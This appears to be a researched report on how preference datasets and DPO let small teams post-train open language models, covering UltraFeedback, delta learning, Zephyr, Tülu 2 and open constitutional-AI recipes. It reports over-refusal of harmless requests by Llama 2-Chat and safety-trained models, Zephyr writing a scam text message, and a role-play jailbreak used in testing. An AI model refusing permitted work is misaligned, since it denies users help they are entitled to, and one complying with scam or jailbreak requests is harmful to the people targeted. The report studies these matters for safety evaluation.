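UltraFeedback took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Four models answered each prompt, picked at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers at once, along with a written standard for each score, and had to explain its ratings. The pool included large and small models from the same family so that answers in one style would vary in quality, and a model trained on the ratings couldn't learn to prefer the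 style itself.

To check the ratings, three students compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4's ratings matched each student's about 60% of the time, while the students' matched one another's 55 to 58% of the time. (Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would give 33%.) By this measure GPT-4 was as good a judge as another student. But Cui and colleagues warn that such models are biased towards certain styles, longer answers and answers in certain positions. When a single model does the rating, its biases affect the whole dataset, whereas the mistakes of many human annotators may partly cancel out.

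They didn't deliberately include conversations about safety, and they note that models trained on UltraFeedback could still produce toxic text if someone provoked them.

### One prompt, from four answers to one pair

One prompt asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The table summarizes the four answers and gives GPT-4's ratings for instruction-following.

| Model | Answer | Rating |
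|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | In the morning or afternoon; ask a professional about the dose | 3 |
| GPT-4 | With a meal containing healthy fats, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | A greeting, then a list: in the morning, after sun, with a meal, at the same time every day | 5 |
| UltraLM-13B | In the morning or early afternoon, or with a meal, plus a note on large weekly doses | 5 |

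GPT-4 marked down its own answer and Falcon's for lack of detail. It gave the two longest answers the top rating, although the user had asked a simple question and GPT-4's shorter answer arguably answered it better.

DPO needs a pair of answers, so it can't use four sets of ratings directly. The best-known way to make the pair comes from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which averaged each answer's four ratings, took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one, and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and the two answers in each pair too easy to tell apart.

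If Llama's answer had the highest average for the vitamin D prompt, there would be a one in three chance that the rejected answer was UltraLM's, which had the same top rating for instruction-following. The finished file would leave out the ratings, the explanations and the other two answers, so that pair would look just like one in which Falcon's answer was rejected.

This method gives one pair per prompt, or about 64,000 in total. To train their own reward model, Cui and colleagues compared all four answers to each prompt with one another and got 340,025 pairs. That is 89% of the possible number, and the rest were presumably ties.

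Averaging also fixes in advance how much each quality counts, and safety wasn't one of the four. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of the pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model trained on safety data did so only 45.2% of the time. The labels therefore carry little information about which answer is safer. This doesn't mean that the dataset teaches harmful behaviour, because most of the prompts have nothing to do with safety. A safety model should therefore be close to 50%, and 45.2% is only just far enough below that to be unlikely by chance.

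### HelpSteer, Tülu 3 and Dolci

NVIDIA kept human annotators for its HelpSteer datasets. For the first two, annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A team can form preference pairs by comparing the ratings of answers to the same prompt. For HelpSteer3, in 2025, annotators compared two answers directly.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, used UltraFeedback's approach on a larger scale for Tülu 3, a family of open assistants it released in 2024. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for the 8-billion-parameter version. Strong models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answered 271,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the answers, and Ai2 paired the best answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. For Olmo 3, a later family of open models, Ai2 built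 a collection called Dolci, which includes some pairs made without a judge to score the answers.

| Dataset | Maker | Pairs | Who judged | Licence | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogues (2022) | Anthropic | About 170,000 | Crowdworkers | MIT | A little over a quarter |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Tsinghua University and others | About 64,000, at one per prompt | GPT-4 | MIT | None added on purpose |
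| HelpSteer2 (2024) | NVIDIA | About 10,000 | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 | No safety rating |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | NVIDIA | More than 40,000 | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 | No separate safety part |
| Tülu 3 mixture, 8B (2024) | Ai2 | About 271,000 | GPT-4o | ODC-BY | Some of the prompts |
| Dolci (2025) | Ai2 | About 260,000 | A GPT model, or model size | ODC-BY | Some of the prompts |

All of these licences allow commercial use, and the CC BY and ODC-BY ones require credit to the makers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page confirms that dataset's MIT licence. Anthropic's dataset is the oldest of the six and the only one with a large part devoted to refusing harmful requests.

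### The price of a label

Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or just under four cents per prompt. The best available figure for human labels is Lambert's 2023 estimate of five to six dollars per comparison for Llama 2-Chat. At that rate, human judgements of one pair per Tülu 3 prompt would have cost about $1.5 million, and $10,000 would have paid for at most 2,000 pairs.

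This comparison is rough, since Lambert's figure is an outsider's estimate for conversations of several turns, and the $10,000 excludes the computation used to generate the answers. But the gap is about 150-fold, so even if human labels cost a tenth of Lambert's estimate, GPT-4o's labels would still be about 15 times cheaper.

### Learning from two weaker models

Tülu 3's recipe is based on the assumption that a model learns best from answers better than its own. Geng and colleagues tested what they call the delta learning hypothesis, that the difference between two answers is enough for a model to learn from, even if both are poor.

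The researchers first tried to make a small Llama model write more bold section headings, a deliberately silly goal. The model normally wrote 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, because it was imitating examples with fewer headings than its own answers. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs had trained it to favor more headings, and nothing in the data set an upper limit. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

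They then tried the idea on Tülu 3. They kept the starting model and, after removing duplicates, the prompts, but replaced the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of the model that wrote the rejected answers | Score after DPO |
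|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | Mostly much stronger models | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The first two rows are the most striking because both models in each pair were worse than the model they helped improve. Data from the best pair worked as well as Tülu 3's own data. It required no judge and, according to Geng and colleagues, only about 6% of the computation for generating answers.

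They give a mathematical explanation for a much simpler kind of model, which answers yes or no by checking which side of a plane a data point falls on. A list of numbers θ sets the direction of the plane, and a perfect model would have direction θ*. Suppose a better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen answers and a worse one, $\theta_r$, supplies the rejected ones. With a simple preference loss, the average update moves the student in the direction

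$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The subtraction cancels any error the teachers share. The better teacher is closer to θ*, so the difference points partly towards θ* even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' remaining errors could still make the student worse, but with thousands of dimensions they rarely line up with the student's errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time would improve a student that is right 80% of the time. A language model is far more complicated, so the proof shows only that the effect is possible in principle.

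The gap between the two models also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved until the chosen answers scored about 0.55 points higher than the rejected ones on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. In those pairs, both answers were much better than anything the student could write, and training lowered the probability of both.

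Size is also only a stand-in for quality. GPT-4o chose the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models. But the 3B model was easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B one, and the student trained on these pairs lost more of its resistance to jailbreaks than one trained on Tülu 3's own pairs.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3, and a failure to repeat it

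Ai2 soon used the method in Olmo 3, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The Dolci dataset combines such pairs with others that a GPT model judged, because each kind improved the model in ways the other didn't. *Olmo 3* (2025) places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT.

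A later test was much less favourable. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with the preference data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which many models had written the answers and another had judged them. Training the OLMo 2 model on this data raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They then kept the prompts but had a single pair of models rewrite all the answers. Training on the rewritten answers lowered the score by 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. For six other models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on answers from one Qwen3 pair again worked much worse than training on the original data.

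They blame style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A program that looked only for bullet points, and guessed when they gave no clue, would pick the chosen answer 75% of the time. In general, for a stylistic feature that appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

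More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this. DPO can therefore lower its loss by learning one model's habits instead of learning to answer well, much as the Llama model did with headings. With many models, the one that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the rejected answer, so bullet points are a less reliable clue to which answer was preferred. Cui and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a pool of 17 models. Curci and colleagues found that adding more models helped even without a judge, though it closed only part of the gap.

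It isn't clear why the two groups got such different results. The size of the student model can't be the whole explanation, because both groups trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A team would be safer using answers from several models, or a mixture like Dolci.

### How many pairs a run needs

A team can also save money by labelling fewer prompts. Guo and colleagues chose which of UltraFeedback's prompts to keep by their preference variance:

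$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j}\big[P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two of the model's own answers to prompt x. The variance ranges from zero, when every comparison is a toss-up, to 0.25, when every comparison has a certain winner. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers are all much the same. "How to hack a computer?" has a high variance because the model might either refuse or give instructions.

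To estimate the variance, they had the model write five answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the existing labels for the top 10% of prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general assistant tasks, rose from 24.2% to 37.0%, compared with 36.4% after training on all the prompts. The lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much by itself, but the other 90% of the labels seem to have added nothing. (Guo and colleagues call these labels human, although they came from GPT-4.)

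A team gets this saving only if it selects the prompts before paying for labels. It must also generate about 300,000 answers to cover UltraFeedback's prompts, and it needs a reward model. That model can be small, since one with 1 billion parameters chose useful prompts well enough in separate tests on other datasets.

In online DPO, generating the answers also takes a lot of compute. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called DOTA that reduces this compute. Earlier methods generated answers to every prompt and then threw most of the answers away. DOTA tries to identify the useful prompts first and generates answers only for those.

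DOTA scores a pair by how much it would change the model, not by the difference in quality between its two answers. Calculating this exactly would require running both the current model and the reference model. The two stay close in online training, so DOTA estimates the change from the current model's probabilities alone. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation to about a third without making the results worse. A team that runs ordinary DPO on a downloaded dataset would save much less.

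### Other developers' habits and terms

These methods make preference data cheaper, but small teams still depend on larger developers' models. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged those in the Tülu 3 mixture. Delta learning needs no judge, but the answers still come from models such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. In UltraFeedback, Llama 2-Chat's answers scored well for honesty, which Cui and colleagues attribute to Meta's RLHF. A team that trains on those ratings therefore gets some of the benefit of Meta's human labels indirectly.

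The trained model can also pick up unwanted habits. Before DPO, Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT on dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. They filtered the dialogues from 1.47 million to about 200,000, partly to remove this habit. A judge's slight preference for longer answers is much harder to see in a file of pairs than a stock phrase, which is easy to notice and remove.

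OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. UltraFeedback contains output from both companies' models, but its own MIT licence has no such restriction. It is unclear how far the companies' terms bind someone who only downloads the dataset. HelpSteer2 largely avoids this problem because people rated the answers and NVIDIA's own models wrote most of them, but it has only about a sixth as many pairs as UltraFeedback.

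## Who took up DPO, and how quickly?

Few people got good results from DPO in its first five months. That changed in October 2023, when Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, a small assistant that outscored Meta's Llama 2-Chat on a popular test with a tenth of the parameters. Within two months, Ai2 had used the same recipe on a model with 70 billion parameters, and the French company Mistral AI had used DPO for its best open model. Meta, which could already afford RLHF, added DPO to its existing methods for Llama 3 in April 2024. DPO opened preference training to small teams, very few of which had managed it before.

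### Zephyr-7B

In an account that Park reproduces in *Model* (2023), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, says that two of the company's researchers were discussing Mistral 7B over coffee. Mistral AI had recently released this strong small model with open weights, and one of the researchers suggested training it with DPO, the new method from Stanford. The next day they looked through the datasets on the Hub and found UltraChat and UltraFeedback, both from Tsinghua. The whole project took a few weeks.

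Tunstall and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, making one pass through a filtered version of UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO, making three passes through UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt, or about 6,000 updates in batches of 32. They used TRL, trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and paid nobody to write or judge answers.

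They tested Zephyr mainly on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2-Chat won 92.7% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%. Zephyr was much worse than the commercial models at maths and coding.

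GPT-4 had also rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so Zephyr had been trained on the preferences of the model that graded it. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge this and add that GPT-4 tends to favour wordy answers. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of a comparable DPO model that Ai2 trained the following month.

How much of the score came from DPO? The team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass through the data at each stage:

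| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO failed without SFT. The model never learned the format of a conversation, and after answering a question it went on printing the markers that separate the speakers. With SFT first, DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and almost nothing on AlpacaEval. SFT alone had brought Mistral 7B close to Llama 2-Chat's score, so the famous result came at least as much from a good base model and GPT-3.5's dialogues as from DPO. The third row is the best evidence for preference training, since the model got worse when trained to imitate the best answers but improved when trained on comparisons between those answers and others.

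### What a run cost

The team's runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. If an A100 rented for $2 an hour, a run would cost $64 to $128, or twice that if SFT and DPO each took that long.

This is the price of repeating a run that somebody else has already worked out. It leaves out the team's other experiments, including the four in the table and a search for the best number of passes at each stage. It also leaves out salaries, fees for using GPT-4 to judge the tests, and the cost of making UltraChat and UltraFeedback. The largest cost left out is that of training Mistral 7B, which Mistral AI paid for before giving the model away. Hugging Face also wasn't a typical small team, since the paper has 14 authors and they used the company's own training cluster.

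### Harmful requests

The team called itself H4, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". But Tunstall and colleagues state that they trained Zephyr to be helpful and did not consider safety, such as whether the model would produce harmful text or give illegal advice. They left this to future work because good synthetic data for safety is harder to put together.

An example in their appendix shows the result. After SFT, the model responded to a request for a scam text message by writing one that asked for the victim's bank details. After DPO, it wrote another, ending with a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. They thought adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO data would probably help.

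*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Ai2's Tülu 2 models, reports that Zephyr wrote toxic text 64% of the time on the ToxiGen test, compared with 0% for Llama 2-Chat. The DPO data probably didn't cause Zephyr's high rate, because when Ai2 trained its own 7-billion-parameter model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, that model's rate fell from 7% to 0.5%.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, suggests another cause in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*. The Zephyr team had filtered stock disclaimers out of UltraChat, and Lambert thinks this shows in the ToxiGen score. Mistral 7B may also have been more prone to toxic text than Llama 2, but it's hard to tell without a score for Zephyr before DPO. In the same post, Lambert argues that any ToxiGen score should be fine for downloadable weights, and that whoever runs a model as a service should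 add filters.

### The five months before Zephyr

Rafailov and colleagues published the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. The people who got it working later gave several reasons for the wait.

Lambert attributes much of it to the learning rate. Zephyr used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while many practitioners start from 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times higher. This can't be the full explanation, because the DPO paper used 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's rate, so anyone who copied its settings would have been in roughly the right range. Lambert also recalls that people spent months trying to carry over recipes from PPO, which may be why so few stayed in that range.

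Data was another obstacle. Lambert suspects that something about UltraFeedback suits DPO particularly well. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024), a set of slides from a Stanford lecture, supports this, since UltraFeedback improved Ai2's model more than Anthropic's older dialogues did. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* argues more broadly that data, tooling and evaluation held open projects back more than the choice of optimizer did.

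The papers on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback both appeared in October 2023, the same month as Zephyr's. MT-Bench, which gave teams a quick way to check whether a chat model had improved, came out in June, after the DPO paper. So the Zephyr team started almost as soon as all its materials were available.

Not all of these materials were essential, since DPO also worked for Tülu 2, which used a different base model (Llama 2), SFT data and code. Tülu 2 shared UltraFeedback and the DPO settings with Zephyr. Those two were probably what people had been missing, although one successful repeat can't prove that either was necessary.

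The Zephyr team also had expert help that other groups lacked. Its members included von Werra and Rasul, who developed TRL and its DPO trainer, and in its paper the team thanked three of DPO's inventors for sharing their insights. A team working only from the DPO paper would have had a harder time.

### The Alignment Handbook

On 10 November 2023, about two weeks after the Zephyr paper, Hugging Face released all the code for training the model in a collection called *The Alignment Handbook*. According to its introduction on PyPI, there were few public resources on how to train on preferences, what data to collect, or how to measure the results.

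Each recipe in the handbook consists of a file with every setting for one training run and the scripts that carry it out. Users could train all the weights across several GPUs, or use LoRA, with or without 4-bit storage, on smaller hardware. To train on their own data, they only had to put it into the right format. The first version covered SFT, reward models, rejection sampling and DPO, but not PPO.

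More recipes followed in 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists one for Google's Gemma 7B on 1 March, one for a coding assistant on 12 March, and one for Zephyr 141B on 12 April. Hugging Face made Zephyr 141B with the start-up Argilla and the South Korean university KAIST, using ORPO instead of DPO.

### Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters

After Zephyr, people wondered whether DPO would work on a large model. Ivison and colleagues answered this in November 2023 by training Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 326,000 examples from many sources, then DPO with Zephyr's data and settings. Lambert writes that the 70-billion-parameter run worked on the first try, which had never happened in Lambert's career.

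At that size, DPO made the model better at conversation in English. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, and its MT-Bench score of 7.89 was the highest of any open model at the time and almost level with GPT-3.5's. But its score on multilingual questions fell from 53.6 to 35.8, perhaps because UltraFeedback is mostly in English. That drop was enough to lower its average over seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1.

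Chatbot Arena is a better check than GPT-4's marks, because its volunteers compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reprints the Arena leaderboard from 22 December 2023, which gives Tülu 2 a rating of 1110 and Llama 2-Chat 1077. That gap means people would choose Tülu 2 about 55% of the time. Both models have the same 70-billion-parameter base, so the difference comes from post-training. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, while Ai2 had used public data and a borrowed recipe for Tülu 2.

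Ai2's post-training wasn't necessarily better in every respect. Many users found Llama 2-Chat too quick to refuse, and volunteers who wanted an answer would have marked it down for that. Tülu 2 was also trained on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model than any Meta had.

The 70-billion-parameter model took about seven days to train on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, which Google provided free through a research programme. DPO took far fewer resources than Meta's human labelling, but a team still needed a sponsor or a large cluster to use it at this size.

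### Hobbyists, start-ups and universities

GitHub's *Scripts for fine-tuning Llama 2 using the Hugging Face TRL library* covers SFT and DPO for smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The 13-billion-parameter model's weights would take 26 GB at 16 bits each, so the scripts must store them in fewer bits. The 7-billion-parameter model may even fit on an RTX 4080.

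By January 2024, beginners could follow a tutorial, *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024), which covers a DPO run on one GPU, from installing the software to testing the result on MT-Bench. It starts from Dolphin, a version of Mistral 7B that the online group Cognitive Computations had already trained with SFT. The same group had published one of the first "uncensored" models in April 2023. Lambert explains in the Stanford slides that developers make such models by deleting refusals from the training data.

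*RLHF 201*, from Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, names Intel's Neural Chat and StableLM Zephyr among the early DPO models and describes DPO as RLHF for the "GPU poor". Universities took it up for narrower purposes. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) used DPO to improve a 9-billion-parameter model's translations from English to Slovene, a task that large laboratories were unlikely to take on. They translated Wikipedia articles with two models and used a program to sort the results into better and worse.

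A few small teams had already managed PPO. Lambert's slides list StableVicuna, released in April 2023, a month before the DPO paper, as the first open RLHF model. It used public datasets. Xwin-LM, released in September, also used PPO, and its largest version was the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but its makers published no details, so others couldn't repeat the work. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model from Berkeley, later used a reward model and reinforcement learning to reach 8.09 on MT-Bench, well above Zephyr. Small teams could therefore do preference training without DPO, and even get better scores, but only DPO had published instructions that ordinary programmers could follow.

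### Mistral and Meta

In November 2023, Lambert had not heard of any commercial model behind a paid interface that used DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and given up. A month later, Mistral AI released Mixtral Instruct, which Jiang and colleagues had trained with SFT and then DPO. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion weights for each token. It scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, and its Chatbot Arena rating of 1121 was the highest of any open model, just above the best version of GPT-3.5 at 1117.

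"Mixtral of Experts" describes the DPO data only as a "paired feedback dataset", without saying who wrote or judged the answers or whether any of the pairs concerned safety. According to Ivison and colleagues, Mistral's previous assistant, based on Mistral 7B, had no preference training. So Mistral may have been using DPO to begin preference training rather than to replace an existing RLHF system.

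Mixtral Instruct's licence allowed anyone to build on it. Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, trained the model with a second round of DPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and said the result outperformed every other mixture-of-experts model on the Hub.

Meta, by contrast, already had the PPO system it had built for Llama 2-Chat. When it released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as its post-training methods. Meta may have found DPO convenient, but it could already afford PPO and would have trained Llama 3 on human preferences even without DPO.

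A month later, Lambert said in the Stanford lecture that DPO had made it much easier to get into alignment research, but that academic groups still lacked the resources, above all human data, to do RLHF the way companies did. Lambert had estimated that a sufficiently broad preference dataset would cost millions of dollars. Companies that paid for their own comparisons still had better data than anyone who downloaded UltraFeedback.

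### DPO in the models of 2025 and 2026

DPO was the last stage of training in Zephyr and Tülu 2, but in later models it usually comes in the middle. The table lists some of the main releases. The last four entries are based on Lambert's course lecture on how recent models use DPO.

| Date | Model | Developer | Place of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Zephyr-7B | Hugging Face | Last stage, after SFT |
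| November 2023 | Tülu 2 | Ai2 | Last stage, after SFT |
| December 2023 | Mixtral Instruct | Mistral AI | After SFT |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | Alongside rejection sampling and PPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | Ai2 | Between SFT and RLVR |
| July 2025 | SmolLM 3 | Hugging Face | After SFT, on worked-out reasoning |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Ai2 | Between SFT and RLVR |
| November 2025 | LFM2 | Liquid AI | Before a final RLVR stage, with partly fresh answers |
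| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA | One offline stage, combined with a second loss |

Several of these developers changed the method. Liquid AI adjusted the loss for answer length, and NVIDIA first scored the data with a reward model, one of the parts that DPO was meant to remove.

Hugging Face and Ai2 account for five of the nine entries. Both publish their methods in detail, and Lambert has worked at both, so the list probably overstates their share of DPO's use. It also can't include companies that keep their training secret. The table therefore shows that DPO remained in use among developers of open models through 2025, but not how common it was across the industry.

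The best-known recipe of 2025, used for DeepSeek's R1, alternated SFT and reinforcement learning and did not include DPO. The leading open recipes of 2026 train many specialist models and combine them through on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes in a November 2026 talk. NVIDIA used that approach for a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

In the course lecture, Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one. It seems to help most when the training data comes from many different teacher models, as it did for Olmo 3. Most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models, and DPO may do less for a model whose earlier training was cleaner. Lambert, who has built several DPO models, presents these as hypotheses.

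New work on DPO data still reached finished models quickly. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, date the delta learning hypothesis to early 2025, less than a year before Olmo 3 was released.

### DPO as a hosted service

A company that doesn't want to manage GPUs can pay someone else to run the training. On 4 November 2026, Oumi added DPO to a platform where businesses build specialised models for their AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Oumi Adds Agent Training Tools While Letting Companies Keep Existing Systems* (2026). Customers can combine it with SFT in a single run, and Oumi suggests using records of an agent's work as training data. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was still open only to selected customers, which fits the general pattern that DPO is easier to offer. Oumi gave no prices, test results or customer names.

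Not every hosted service has a ready-made DPO option. According to the comparison of training software that Hugging Face published in March 2026, Tinker, a managed cloud service, offers only basic building blocks, so users have to write the DPO loss themselves. A programmer can do this with little trouble, but it is a real obstacle for a business that doesn't have one.

### Counting the users

Nobody has a reliable count of DPO's users. Tags on the Hub could help identify the DPO models among the 130,000 trained with TRL, but uploaders choose their own tags, and one enthusiast can upload dozens of near-identical versions.

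The Alignment Handbook had 5,172 stars and 442 forks on GitHub in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. A star shows only that someone was interested. A fork is a personal copy of the code, which is closer to actual use, but many people never run the code they fork, and others run it without making a fork.

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard from December 2023 lists 14 models, four of them with open weights. At least two of those four (Mixtral Instruct and Tülu 2) were trained with DPO. Seven months after the paper, DPO was already common among the strongest open models, though a sample of four can't show how common it was among the thousands of weaker ones.

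Five of the nine training software systems in Hugging Face's comparison have a DPO trainer. The other four have no preference training. Of these, Tinker leaves the choice of loss to its users, while veRL, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL specialise in reinforcement learning.

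## Can a small team copy safety training when it sets out to?

Small teams have copied one part of safety training well. They can teach a model to refuse most of the harmful requests in a test, in one case with only about 3,500 training examples. Most of the improvement came from SFT. Adding DPO sometimes helped, but in several projects it changed nothing or made refusals less reliable. Many teams didn't check whether their models also refused more harmless requests, and those that checked usually found that they did.

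### An open version of constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the constitution), and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. This replaces most of the human labels for harmlessness. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) gives a complete recipe for doing this with open models.

The team started with prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written to provoke bad answers. Given a prompt about how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, Mistral 7B Instruct might begin by advising the user to pick a target phone. The program then prompted the model to criticise this answer under one of Anthropic's principles, such as whether it was illegal or dangerous, and to rewrite it. The rewritten answer became the chosen one and the original the rejected one. The team used half of the 42,600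 prompts for SFT and half for preference pairs, which gave it about 21,300 pairs without paying anyone to judge them. The process needed some adjustment because the model sometimes missed violations or opened its revision with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response".

The team trained the models in a similar way to Zephyr, mixing the new data into both stages. It tested them on ten new prompts, then repeated the test with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without rules. The table shows how often each model avoided undesirable content.

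| Training | Plain prompts | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Constitutional SFT only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constitutional SFT and DPO | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With so few prompts, the difference under the jailbreak could be chance. The last two rows are identical, so the test doesn't show that DPO added anything to SFT. Scores on MT-Bench didn't fall, and adding some of the constitutional data to SFT raised them from about 6.25 to 6.38. But the team didn't test the models on harmless requests that sound suspicious. One of its ten "harmful" prompts asked how to keep tabs on a spouse's whereabouts, which could have an innocent answer, so a model that refused anything doubtful would have scored well.

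Changing the constitution was easy. The team rewrote two principles so the model would refuse bad requests sarcastically, in the style of xAI's Grok. After DPO, this version avoided undesirable content on nine of ten prompts even under the jailbreak. It was also too snarky, and Hugging Face recommended the SFT version instead.

Other people could repeat the work with few resources. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) describe repeating it for an AI alignment course in one month, at four to five hours a week. They used the existing code and data, then compared alternative constitutions. *contextual constitutional ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar project that ran DPO on a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B.

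### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

If somebody asks how to break into a car, clear instructions are more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. When annotators can only mark which answer they prefer overall, the label doesn't show this conflict. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore collected two judgements of each pair of answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The Peking University group also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

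This took far more work than Hugging Face's project. More than 28 annotators, working with an AI system, labelled answers to 44,600 prompts and produced 166,800 preference records, all of which a small team can download. Ji and colleagues also deliberately used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which can be trained on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs.

They trained their own model with a reinforcement learning method called Safe RLHF, not DPO. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses both scores to train the language model to give helpful answers within a limit on harm. With Llama 3 as the base, the trained model beat its starting point in 92.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 87.8% on helpfulness. Ordinary RLHF with one combined label won 86.8% and 82.5%. The separate labels probably helped, but the two methods also used different algorithms.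 The starting model was easy to beat because it had only been trained to imitate a public instruction dataset. The trained model could also still tend to refuse harmless questions, despite its high win rate for helpfulness.

*BSO* (2026) describes two ways to use such labels with DPO. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness first, then for safety in a second run. SafeDPO edits the dataset, swapping the two answers in a pair when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. It also requires a larger margin on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. A team that already runs DPO could add SafeDPO with a short script and a small change to the loss.

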